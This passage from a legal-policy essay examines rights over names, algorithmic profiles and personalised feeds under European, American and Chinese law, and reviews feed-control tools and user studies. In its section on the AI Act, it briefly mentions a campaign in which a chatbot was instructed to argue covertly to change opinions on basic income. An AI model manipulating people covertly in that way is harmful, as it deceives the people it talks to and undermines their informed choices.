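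### Two decisions about surnames

De Varennes and Kuzborska point out in *Human Rights and a Person's Name* that early human rights treaties contained no specific right to one's own name. People who wanted to change their names therefore had to rely on the right to privacy. In 1994, two international bodies decided such cases within four weeks of each other and reached opposite results.

In *Case of Stjerna v. Finland* (1994), all nine judges of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in Finland's refusal to let a Helsinki man change his surname from Stjerna to Tavaststjerna. Tavaststjerna was the name of an ancestor whose son, born out of wedlock in 1764, had been called only Stjerna. Finns misspelt the man's Swedish surname as "Säärna" or "Stjerba", which delayed his post, and the name had earned him a nickname based on the Swedish word for a churn. The European Commission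 of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had sided with Finland by only twelve votes to nine.

The judges agreed that a person's name is part of private life. They said that forcing someone to change names would be an interference, but refusing a new name is not necessarily one. Since national rules differed widely, Finland had a wide margin of appreciation. The judges thought Stjerna's difficulties were no worse than those of many other Europeans in an age of migration, and that almost any name can be distorted. His last ancestor called Tavaststjerna had died more than 200 years earlier. He could also have picked another name, since a Finnish guide listed about 7,000 surnames that had fallen out of use. But for someone who wanted a particular family's name, the number of alternatives mattered little, as in Raz's example of the hundred identical houses.

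The Human Rights Committee's *Coeriel et al. v. The Netherlands* (1994) concerned two Dutchmen who had become Hindus and wanted to train as priests in India. The Committee is a group of experts who examine complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. A Dutch court had let the men take Hindu first names, but the justice minister refused them Hindu surnames, saying that they hadn't shown they needed the names for their studies and that the names had religious connotations and did not sound Dutch.

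The Committee described privacy as the part of life in which people can "freely express" their identity, alone or with others, and considered a surname an important component of identity. The refusal was lawful under Dutch rules, but the Committee held that it also had to be reasonable in the circumstances. It found none of the grounds for refusal reasonable and concluded that the Netherlands had violated the men's right to privacy. Nisuke Ando, one of the dissenting members, pointed out that tax offices, insurers and electoral registers all rely on surnames, and that the Committee had no evidence beyond the men's statements that priests needed a Hindu surname.

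This definition of privacy is the closest any of these bodies has come to Agre's, and it also depends on the word "reasonable". The Committee asked whether the Netherlands had a good enough reason to refuse, whereas the Strasbourg judges asked whether Stjerna had suffered enough inconvenience to have a valid complaint. De Hert criticises *Stjerna* for this, arguing that if choosing a name were a liberty, the government would have to prove a compelling interest in restricting it, and the citizen would not have to prove serious inconvenience. Judge Wildhaber, who agreed with the result in *Stjerna*, also disliked the distinction between interfering and failing to help, because the same refusal can be described as either.

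The facts also differed. The two Dutchmen had a vocation at stake, and their country had already accepted half of each new name. They had lost at the European Commission in 1992, but they relied there on freedom of religion and the ban on discrimination, so that decision doesn't show how Strasbourg would have ruled on their privacy claim. The Committee's findings also have less legal force than a judgment, and the Dutch government later described the remedy it gave the men as voluntary.

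The European Court of Human Rights still follows *Stjerna*. *Case of Sahiner v. Austria* (2025) concerned a woman registered at birth as Özlem, a name her father had insisted on. Her mother had called her Lemilia since birth, and her friends and colleagues also used that name. Austrian law allows only "common" forenames, and officials couldn't find Lemilia among some 36,000 female names. She produced a Brazilian driving licence issued to another Lemilia, but they still refused the change. The judges unanimously found no violation. They held that states have no general duty to let people change their names, though particular circumstances can create one, and noted that her friends could go on calling her Lemilia.

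Austria lost a case in 2023 over removing the prefix "von" from the surnames of people who had used it for a very long time. Article 8 therefore protects an identity that the state has already recorded much better than one a person is still trying to establish. This makes it an awkward basis for the identity-construction conception, because constructing an identity mostly means becoming something new.

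### Do these rights bind companies?

The website acted on a label that Farah had neither asked for nor seen, which makes her case more like that of someone forced to take a new name than like Stjerna's. But a company did this, and the Convention binds states. Rouvroy's gloss on Agre's definition adds that the constraints may come "from the state or from others", but under the Convention a person can complain about others only by arguing that the state should have protected her from them.

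The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that argument many times. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him, and the judges found that Romanian courts had failed to protect him properly. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. Finland violated his rights because its law gave the police no way to identify who had posted it. The advertisement was a false public profile of the boy, so the case concerned his identity as well as his safety, though the judges emphasised the danger to a child.

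Farah would first have to sue the site in her own country and lose. She could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights that her country's law had left her unprotected. For less serious harms between individuals, the Court accepts that ordinary civil remedies may be enough. It also asks whether the duty a person wants to place on the state is "narrow and precise" or "broad and indeterminate". A duty to make websites explain why they show someone a post looks fairly precise, but she would probably lose if she asked the state to prevent feeds from misleading people about themselves, because that duty doesn't look precise.

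Some judgments on group prejudice might help Farah. In a 2023 case against Russia, the court let gay and transgender people complain about hostile statements by public figures that named none of them, because the statements were severe enough to affect the private life of everyone in the group. In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), it objected to stereotypes because they prevent people from being assessed individually. Portuguese judges had reduced a woman's compensation after a failed operation partly because they assumed that sex mattered less to a woman of fifty. Like profiling software, they inferred something about an individual from her reference class. But a feed of posts for conservative Muslim women is neither hostile nor a decision about money, so Farah would have trouble meeting the severity threshold.

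German courts, by contrast, have had to interpret private law in the light of basic rights since the *Lüth* judgment of 1958, so constitutional values affect disputes between a citizen and a company, which lawyers call indirect horizontal effect. In November 2019 the constitutional court applied this principle in a case brought by a man convicted of murder in 1982, who wanted *Der Spiegel* to stop its online archive from coming up in searches for his name. The court said that, between private parties, informational self-determination protects people from being pinned to characteristics, types or profiles that they cannot influence, by others who use their data in ways they cannot follow. This protection concerns profiles that matter for developing one's personality and taking part in society as an equal.

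The passage closely matches Hildebrandt's argument against overdetermination. But the man won on a different ground, because he objected to published articles rather than hidden processing. The passage shows how the judges would approach a commercial profile, but they were not deciding a case about one.

The European Union's Court of Justice came closest to such a decision in *Google Spain* (2014). It found that the search results for a person's name give anyone a more or less detailed profile of that person, and that this can seriously interfere with the rights to privacy and data protection. The judgment concerns idem identity, because the harm lies in what other people see. Courts have gone further when governments do the profiling. In 2020 a court in The Hague used Article 8 to stop SyRI, a Dutch system that combined official records to predict welfare fraud, because outsiders couldn't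 check how it worked.

No court appears to have held that a company's choice of posts for a user interferes with her identity. This may be partly because the threshold is high and the harm is hard to prove. Users can also rely on data protection statutes, which don't require them to prove any effect on their identity.

### The American contrast

The US Supreme Court once came close to recognising a right of self-definition. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which upheld the right to abortion, it described liberty as including "the right to define one's own concept of existence". It repeated the passage in 2003, when it struck down a Texas law against gay sex. In 2015 it based the right to same-sex marriage partly on people's freedom to make intimate choices that define their identity.

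*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled *Casey*. In response to the passage, the majority wrote that people may think and say what they like about existence and meaning, but are not always free to act on those beliefs. It held that the Constitution protects a liberty it doesn't mention only if that liberty is deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. The majority said that its decision cast no doubt on rights unrelated to abortion, but in 2024 the Court applied the same historical test and ruled against a woman who wanted a visa for her husband. A right not to be profiled would have little chance under that test. In 1977 and again in 2011, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution might protect some interest in keeping personal data private.

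An American Farah would face an earlier obstacle, because the Constitution restrains governments and generally not companies. It can even protect the company. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms remove or demote posts, and the industry group NetChoice challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that when a platform selects and orders posts by its own standards, the First Amendment protects this as expression, much as it protects a newspaper editor's choices.

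The majority's reasoning did not cover feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. Justice Barrett doubted that an algorithm expresses anything if it just gives users what it predicts they will like. So the feeds with the weakest claim to protection are those like Ana's music app, which bases its choices on her own clicks and is most likely to create a feedback loop. Most real feeds are mixed. X mainly adds up predictions of what a viewer will do, but it also applies labels that reflect its own view of which posts deserve to spread.

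California and New York have tested this gap with laws, passed in 2024, that bar companies from giving minors feeds personalised from their data unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged the Californian law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked its rule on displaying the number of likes but refused to block its rules on feeds. The court held that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how that feed works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. In November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok each brought their own challenge, which requires judges to look at individual feeds.

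Companies may also take a legal risk by arguing that their feeds are speech. A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after TikTok recommended videos of people choking themselves until they passed out. American law normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this immunity did not cover the recommendations, reasoning from *Moody* that they were TikTok's own speech. Other courts have continued to apply the immunity to recommendations, so a company may be able to claim both immunity and free-speech protection in some parts of the country but only one of them in others.

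## What can a person do in law about a profile or a personalised feed?

European Union regulations bind companies directly, so Farah can rely on them against the website without having to argue that a state should have protected her. Suppose she has moved from London to a district of Amsterdam with many Muslim residents, and the site is a video platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Her feed is again full of videos for conservative Muslim women. Two laws help her most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Directive in 2018, governs what the platform does with her data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs how platforms run their feeds.

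### Seeing the profile

Under the GDPR, profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, for example to predict their interests, behaviour or movements. Estimating whether Farah will watch a video to the end is therefore profiling, even if the platform never gives her a label. Article 15 lets her demand a copy of her personal data, free of charge and normally within a month.

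In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided they relate to the person. A platform's guess at Farah's interests is an assessment of her in the same sense. National data protection authorities said in joint guidelines from 2018 that a company must tell people which segments it has placed them in.

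The platform can protect its trade secrets, which may include its model and weights. It may also have little to show Farah, because a ranking system can store her tastes as several hundred unlabelled numbers, calculate its predictions when she opens the app, and delete the predictions straight afterwards. The GDPR requires intelligible answers, but possibly no one at the company knows what a given number means. Farah can therefore learn how the company sees her only if it describes her in terms a person could understand.

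Farah's position is stronger when the profile concerns her religion. Companies may not process data that reveal religious beliefs or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice extended this protection to data that reveal such things only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put the names of officials' partners online, from which readers could deduce the officials' sexual orientation. The platform therefore probably needs Farah's explicit consent for a label such as "interested in conservative Islam". It could answer that it predicts what people watch, not what they believe, and this argument would be more convincing if the platform had used only her address.

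### Correcting an opinion or a prediction

Article 16 lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data, which is straightforward for a wrong date of birth. The accuracy of an assessment depends on the purpose of the record. The judges in *Nowak* explained that an exam script shows what a candidate knew on the day, so candidates can't use this right to improve their answers afterwards, though they could use it if somebody had mixed up the scripts.

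A prediction is harder to challenge as inaccurate. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. If he never develops it, the record was not necessarily wrong, because it stated only that he was more likely to. Suppose the platform gives Farah a 30 per cent chance of finishing a video for conservative Muslim women, because 300 of 1,000 earlier users from her district finished one. She can object that she is progressive, but the figure is still accurate for those users. If the record instead reads "conservative Muslim", she can demand that it be corrected, and the company has to restrict its use of the label while it checks.

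This right therefore works well against labels but badly against the probabilities that modern feeds mainly use. Farah can add a statement to the record, but the company needn't let it affect the ranking. She might do better to challenge the reference class, as the defendant's lawyer did with the risk score. The GDPR's recitals guide how courts read the law but create no duties themselves. In one of them, the lawmakers urge companies to use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling. Farah could argue that guessing a woman's religious outlook from her postcode is not an appropriate procedure.

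### Objecting to the profile

Farah can also try to stop the profiling altogether. Her chances depend on the legal ground that the company has chosen for it.

| Legal ground | What Farah can do | When the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Her consent | Withdraw it at any time, without a reason | Never, for future profiling on this ground |
| The company's legitimate interests | Object, for reasons to do with her own situation | If it shows compelling grounds that outweigh hers |
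| Its contract with her | Argue that the service doesn't need profiling | If profiling really is necessary for the service |

She can end profiling for direct marketing without giving any reason, but that covers the advertisements and not the videos between them.

Companies have an incentive to rely on the contract, because users can't object to processing that a contract requires. The Court of Justice made this harder in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it doubted that a social network needs personalised content, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. A video platform has to choose somehow among millions of uploads, but it could choose by popularity or let people search.

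Farah has unusually good personal reasons to object to the profiling, because she has lost touch with relatives after misreading her feed. But she can only get the profiling stopped, and she may have liked some of what the platform showed her, such as cooking videos. The GDPR gives her no right to a profile that suits her better.

### Is a ranking a decision?

Article 22 protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone, including those based on profiling, if the decisions have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, they usually have to let the person challenge the result before a human. Two rulings about credit scores have made the article much stronger.

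In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not have got an explanation from either company, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if people don't invoke it.

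In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not, as a general rule, exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

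Farah might learn from such an explanation, for example, that 14 of her first 20 videos were for conservative Muslim women, and that only two would have been if she lived across the river. But the GDPR clearly guarantees this kind of explanation only for decisions under Article 22, so her right to one may depend on whether ranking a feed counts as such a decision.

No human arranges Farah's feed, and the word "decision" is very broad after *SCHUFA*, so the difficult condition is that the decision must have a significant effect. Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, with exceptions such as repeatedly showing expensive loans to someone in financial trouble. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, does not rule out that showing someone specific content is a "decision", notably where the consequences can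 be serious (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). *EU digital laws mapping the interplays*, an overview of how these laws fit together, goes further and states that it "would be considered" one. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The interplay between the GDPR and DSA*, which comments on an earlier draft of the Board's guidelines, mentions recommendations of housing and jobs as cases that need particular attention.

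Meta objected during the consultation that the draft misapplied Article 22 to ordinary recommender systems. That objection is reasonable for most videos. Farah's case falls between recommending a cooking clip and hiding a job offer. Losing touch with one's family is serious, but hundreds of rankings contributed to it, no single one had much effect, and she drew the false conclusion herself. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a feed, and I would not expect a judge to first apply Article 22 to one in a case like hers.

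If a court treated the feed as a decision, the platform would probably ask every user for explicit consent, and most would click "I agree". Farah would gain her explanation and the right to have an employee review her feed. In 2019, Hildebrandt thought the GDPR could give people effective rights against overdetermination by machines. The two rulings support her view for credit, where a person has one score and one refusal to contest.

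### When a model is about nobody

The GDPR covers only information about people whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. A model trained on ten million users may contain only general patterns, such as how often women in their twenties finish a certain type of video. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB refused to assume that such models are anonymous, because people can sometimes extract training data from them. But if the chance of extracting anyone's data is insignificant, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself.

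It applies again once the platform uses the model on Farah's account, because the prediction is about her. So she can ask about the prediction, but she can't demand to know what the model has learned about her neighbours, including the patterns that led to her feed.

A related problem arises when data carry a code instead of a name. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2014 that the law should cover data that single a person out without naming her, and a recital of the GDPR now mentions singling out as a means of identification. In September 2025, however, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. If the platform sent Farah's viewing history to an analytics firm under a number instead of her name, the firm might have no duties to her under data protection law.

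### A feed without profiling

The DSA regulates feeds directly, so Farah doesn't have to prove a significant effect. Under Article 27, platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article only requires platforms to describe the options they offer for changing those parameters and make them easy to reach, though Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* interprets it as ultimately letting users adjust them. Platforms don't have to disclose the exact weights. All users get the same text, so Farah may read that location counts without learning whether it explains her own feed.

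Article 38 is more useful to her. For each recommender system, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Such a feed can't learn from her clicks, which breaks the feedback loop. It may still not help her if the platform fills it with whatever is popular nearby, because she would see much the same videos. The platform could argue that this isn't profiling, since under the 2018 guidelines a company can sort customers by age or sex without profiling them, as long as it makes no predictions about them.

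The EDPB also wants platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards the profiled one, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled one is on. Without this last rule, Farah's profile would still be up to date whenever she switched back. Meta replied that neither law requires platforms to stop. Article 38 covers only the feed, but the GDPR forbids companies from collecting more data than their purpose needs, and it is hard to see why a platform would need data for a ranking profile once she has turned off profiled ranking. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could still side with Meta.

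### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the best-known lawsuit about these options. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, Meta didn't display it prominently, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them. In April 2025 the group and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom also asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order.

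On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of feed permanent, so that it holds when she reopens the app or moves to another part of it. If Meta didn't comply, it would have to pay 100,000 euros a day, up to 5 million. The judge also wanted the option to be easy to reach on the home pages and in Reels, Meta's short-video section. The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), an analysis of the case, highlights that user autonomy is fundamental to democracy and that companies may not wear people down with repeated choices. This is close to Rouvroy's reason for protecting autonomy. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that Bits of Freedom had made a similar argument before a national election, saying that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they see and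 why.

Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that Meta said it couldn't make the changes in two weeks, and that the appeal court allowed it more time. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros, according to MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026). Meta announced a further challenge.

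The order is provisional and covers only Meta's users in the Netherlands, so it does not bind Farah's video platform, though someone could sue that platform too. It shows that a civil court will enforce the DSA without waiting for a regulator. Under the order, users who never choose a feed still get the profiled one.

Regulators have moved more slowly. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X, over matters such as its blue ticks and advertising records, not its feed. Zhao (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* ("The EU closes in on algorithmic addiction"), reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against a short-video platform over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides.

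### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under Article 5, this ban applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must also take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm.

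Farah's platform would not meet the ban's first condition, since it used her address to predict viewing and deceived nobody on purpose. The secret campaign about basic income would probably meet it, because the chatbot had instructions to argue covertly. But the campaign changed few minds, and a slightly different opinion on a benefit is hardly significant harm. The ban comes closer to applying to the situation in the Facebook document about teenagers who felt useless, if a company used such knowledge to sell them something that damaged their health.

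The threshold keeps the ban from covering ordinary advertising and persuasion, which is sensible for an outright prohibition. It also excludes most of what worries defenders of the identity-construction conception, because an inspector can rarely document a narrower outlook as a harm. Under the Act, Farah could report a system to the authorities but could not claim compensation.

### Reforms that are not yet law

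These rights could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Commission presented the amendments as technical and said they would preserve the same standard of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Commission's draft would have tied the definition of personal data more closely to what each organisation can identify, much as in *EDPS v SRB*. It would also have loosened Article 22 and let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection.

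The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data and clarify when coded data fall under it. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), Rudl (2026) criticises the position for opening personal data to AI training. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, where the political camps were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Until they agree, Farah's rights under the GDPR stay as they are.

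The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position yet. The Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

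Consumer law protects people's commercial decisions, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal explicitly defines these to include continuing to use a service. The man who opened a video app for fish recipes and stayed for arguments would then have made a commercial decision with every video, and a design that manipulated him into staying could be unlawful even though he bought nothing.

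Article 17 of the proposal would mostly require companies to let people turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She compares the result to cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported action on addictive design wanted people to opt in, though this group already favoured regulation.

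ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, rejects the whole category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that "excessive" use could describe books and television too. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but the case for an off switch doesn't depend on a diagnosis, since most people in the screen-time experiment chose limits that restricted their use.

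The proposal would help Farah less. It would ban advertisements based on sensitive data such as religion, extending a rule that already applies to online platforms, but her complaint is about ordinary videos. An off switch for autoplay would not change which videos are selected.

### China's tag rule

China regulates the profile more directly. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell users that they use such systems and to publish the systems' basic principles. Companies must offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Article 17 also requires companies to let users select or delete the tags based on their personal characteristics that are used for recommendations.

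Under this rule Farah could delete the tag "conservative Muslim" without proving it false, and keep "cooking". Under the GDPR she has to show that a label is inaccurate or object to the profiling as a whole. The Chinese rule also applies to small services, whereas Article 38 of the DSA covers only the very largest. But the rule is written for profiles made of tags, and a system that stores tastes as unnamed numbers may have none to delete. The maximum fine for breaking it is only 100,000 yuan, roughly 12,000 euros.

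The same rules also let the state influence what people see. Companies must promote "mainstream values" and display approved content prominently, such as on home pages and in lists of trending searches. They may not use unlawful or harmful information as a tag for someone's interests, and the authorities have a large say in what counts as harmful. So Chinese users can edit the interests a company assigns to them, but only within what the government tolerates. This constraint would be hard to call reasonable under Agre's definition.

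## Does control over one's profile and feed remove the constraint?

Chinese law requires platforms to let users edit their inferred interests, and several platforms now offer this even where no law requires it. The argument for such tools is that they could let Farah dispute a platform's picture of her, as she can dispute her friends' pictures of her. If she can read, correct and steer that picture, she helps make it, and it becomes harder to call her feed an unreasonable constraint.

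### From Brown's proposal to working tools

Brown wants recommender systems to be controllable, so that people get posts they would endorse on reflection, and explainable, so that people like Farah don't misread their feeds. The smallest form of control he discusses is a survey question, such as whether a user wants more varied posts, whose answer affects the ranking. Middleware goes further. It is independent software that re-ranks a feed by rules the user has chosen, such as a filter from a group of universities that might favour reliable sources. The most ambitious option is a recommender that people can talk to, or an AI assistant that finds material for them so they don't have to open the app.

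Brown also wants systems to explain how much weight they gave to each kind of similarity, such as behaviour or location. Some systems rank items with an opaque model and produce an explanation afterwards, which gives little insight into how the model works. Others use a model that people can interpret from the start. He accepts that the most sophisticated recommenders are still very hard to explain.

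Platforms have since released simpler versions of some of these ideas. Instagram launched Your Algorithm for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the whole app in June 2026, according to its *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users see an AI-written summary of their interests and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. Posts recommended because of an interest carry a label such as "From Running". From the label, Farah can see which interest a post matches, but not why Instagram assigned her that interest.

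On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that the request changes her feed for three days and that other people can repost it to change theirs. In the United States, YouTube is testing a custom feed that users describe in a sentence, such as a request for short guided meditations after work. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) describes a setting for how often videos on certain topics appear and a filter that blocks chosen words and their synonyms. Meta's *User Control* lists other feeds people can choose, such as a Facebook tab for friends' updates and Threads feeds that users build around particular topics or people.

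### Whether the feed obeys

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes the system behind Your Algorithm. A language model proposes interests based on a user's recent activity. The system then searches her history for events that support each interest, drops any interest with fewer than three, and shows her a ranked selection of the rest. If she adds painting, the system looks for painting videos, temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top places for them. Her edits override anything the system infers later.

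When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5 per cent accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 per cent came from videos they had watched without caring about the subject, and 29 per cent had been passing interests. So the editing tool lets people correct a system that wrongly infers interest from viewing.

Edits also have a measurable effect. Users who declared new interests and then watched more than ten videos received a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6 per cent of those interests. In a randomised experiment, switching off the parts of the system that serve these requests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Many new interests would therefore have received a matching video anyway, perhaps because people often ask for things they already watch.

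Users liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations, but spent 10 per cent less time on each matching video. This pattern would make sense if people ask for videos they endorse but spend longer on videos that catch their attention. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and the matching videos may have suited people's tastes less precisely. If the pattern is real, a company that ranks videos by viewing time loses a little viewing time whenever it gives users what they ask for.

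TikTok's "Not interested" button works well until the user's behaviour changes. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts and copied one account's viewing history onto others, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently. In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got feeds that were 30.5 per cent cooking videos. Skipping the videos cut this to 16 per cent, and marking them "Not interested" cut it to 4.75 per cent, close to what an account with no such history sees.

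The researchers then ran a longer experiment 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos of showing no interest, some accounts began watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, those that resumed watching soon saw significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it in 11 of the 15 runs. Among accounts that had pressed the button, this happened in 5 of the 15. Someone who takes up cooking again may welcome this, but someone trying to give up betting who watches a few clips in a weak moment will not. The accounts did not like, comment or follow as real users do, and few real users are as persistent.

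### Who uses the controls

Most people seem to leave the settings alone. Brown cites research which found that many users see no value in controls, though he notes that it concerned simple ones such as "See fewer posts like this". According to TikTok, people had used its keyword filters on over 200 million words by June 2025, which is about one word for every five of its more than one billion monthly users. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, 21 participants said they marked posts as "Not interested", but only 3 mentioned choosing topics from a list of interests. Companies' design decisions may partly explain this, since TikTok puts "Not interested" in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

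Controls also demand attention. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), researchers paid people $15 to rate news articles and gave some of them sliders to set the number of articles on each topic. To check that people were reading, they hid instructions in ten articles, and 44 of the 146 participants failed to follow at least five. Unpaid users are unlikely to study their settings more carefully. There is also little research on how declared interests affect the news people see. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports finding no news recommender papers that used declared interests as a signal.

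More settings may not help much. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a tool for designing one's own feed on Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions with increasing numbers of controls. The versions with more controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check and repair the result mattered more than the number of controls.

Low use of these controls does more harm than low use of many other rights. A patient who never asks for her medical file usually loses nothing, but a feedback loop keeps influencing a user who never opens the settings. Ana has no reason to open them, because her feed seems to suit her.

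### Seeing a profile without changing it

Seeing their profile might prompt people to think about their habits even if they never edit it. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell et al., 2025) tested this with 14 daily YouTube users, who downloaded their viewing histories of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 videos. A language model extracted topics from the transcripts, and software drew a map that showed each video as a dot and placed similar videos close together. Colours marked videos people had found by searching, and a slider showed how the map had grown over the years.

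Nine of the 14 participants found the inferred categories accurate, and 12 said the map helped them consider whether their viewing matched their goals. One was shocked at how much time she had spent on videos she didn't really want to watch. Another asked whether her map had changed because she had changed or because the algorithm had. The map can't show which, since it would look the same either way. The study is also weak evidence about most people, because all the participants had degrees and a researcher was there to prompt them. Several said they intended to change their habits, but nobody checked whether they did.

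Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 ChatGPT users what they would like to do about inferences drawn from their chats, and the answers depended on what was wrong with the inference. Participants wanted to correct or withdraw the 22 inferences (of 215) that were both wrong and uncomfortable, as when the tool treated details in a pasted job advertisement as facts about the person who pasted it. Another 15 were accurate but uncomfortable, such as one about unpublished research, and participants mostly wanted to limit who could use these. They also wanted inferences from a single task to expire, such as the interest in acting that the tool inferred from one participant's brainstorming session for a business course.

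Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose controls when a system draws an inference, while it keeps the inference, and when it shares it with someone else. A right to correct errors would address only some of these complaints. They recognise that asking for approval every time could become a burden. Their study recorded what people said they wanted during a 90-minute session, which is a poor guide to how many would use such controls for years.

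### What editing leaves in place

Someone who edits a profile accepts its categories. TikTok offers a little over ten popular topics, which it says users can turn down but not remove entirely. Free text is much more flexible, but users still have to describe themselves by topics they want more or less of. If Farah types "progressive Islam", she will get more of it, and her profile will place her on one side of a division when she might have preferred not to choose. This objection is strong against a fixed list but fairly weak against free text, since people also use ready-made words when they describe themselves to friends.

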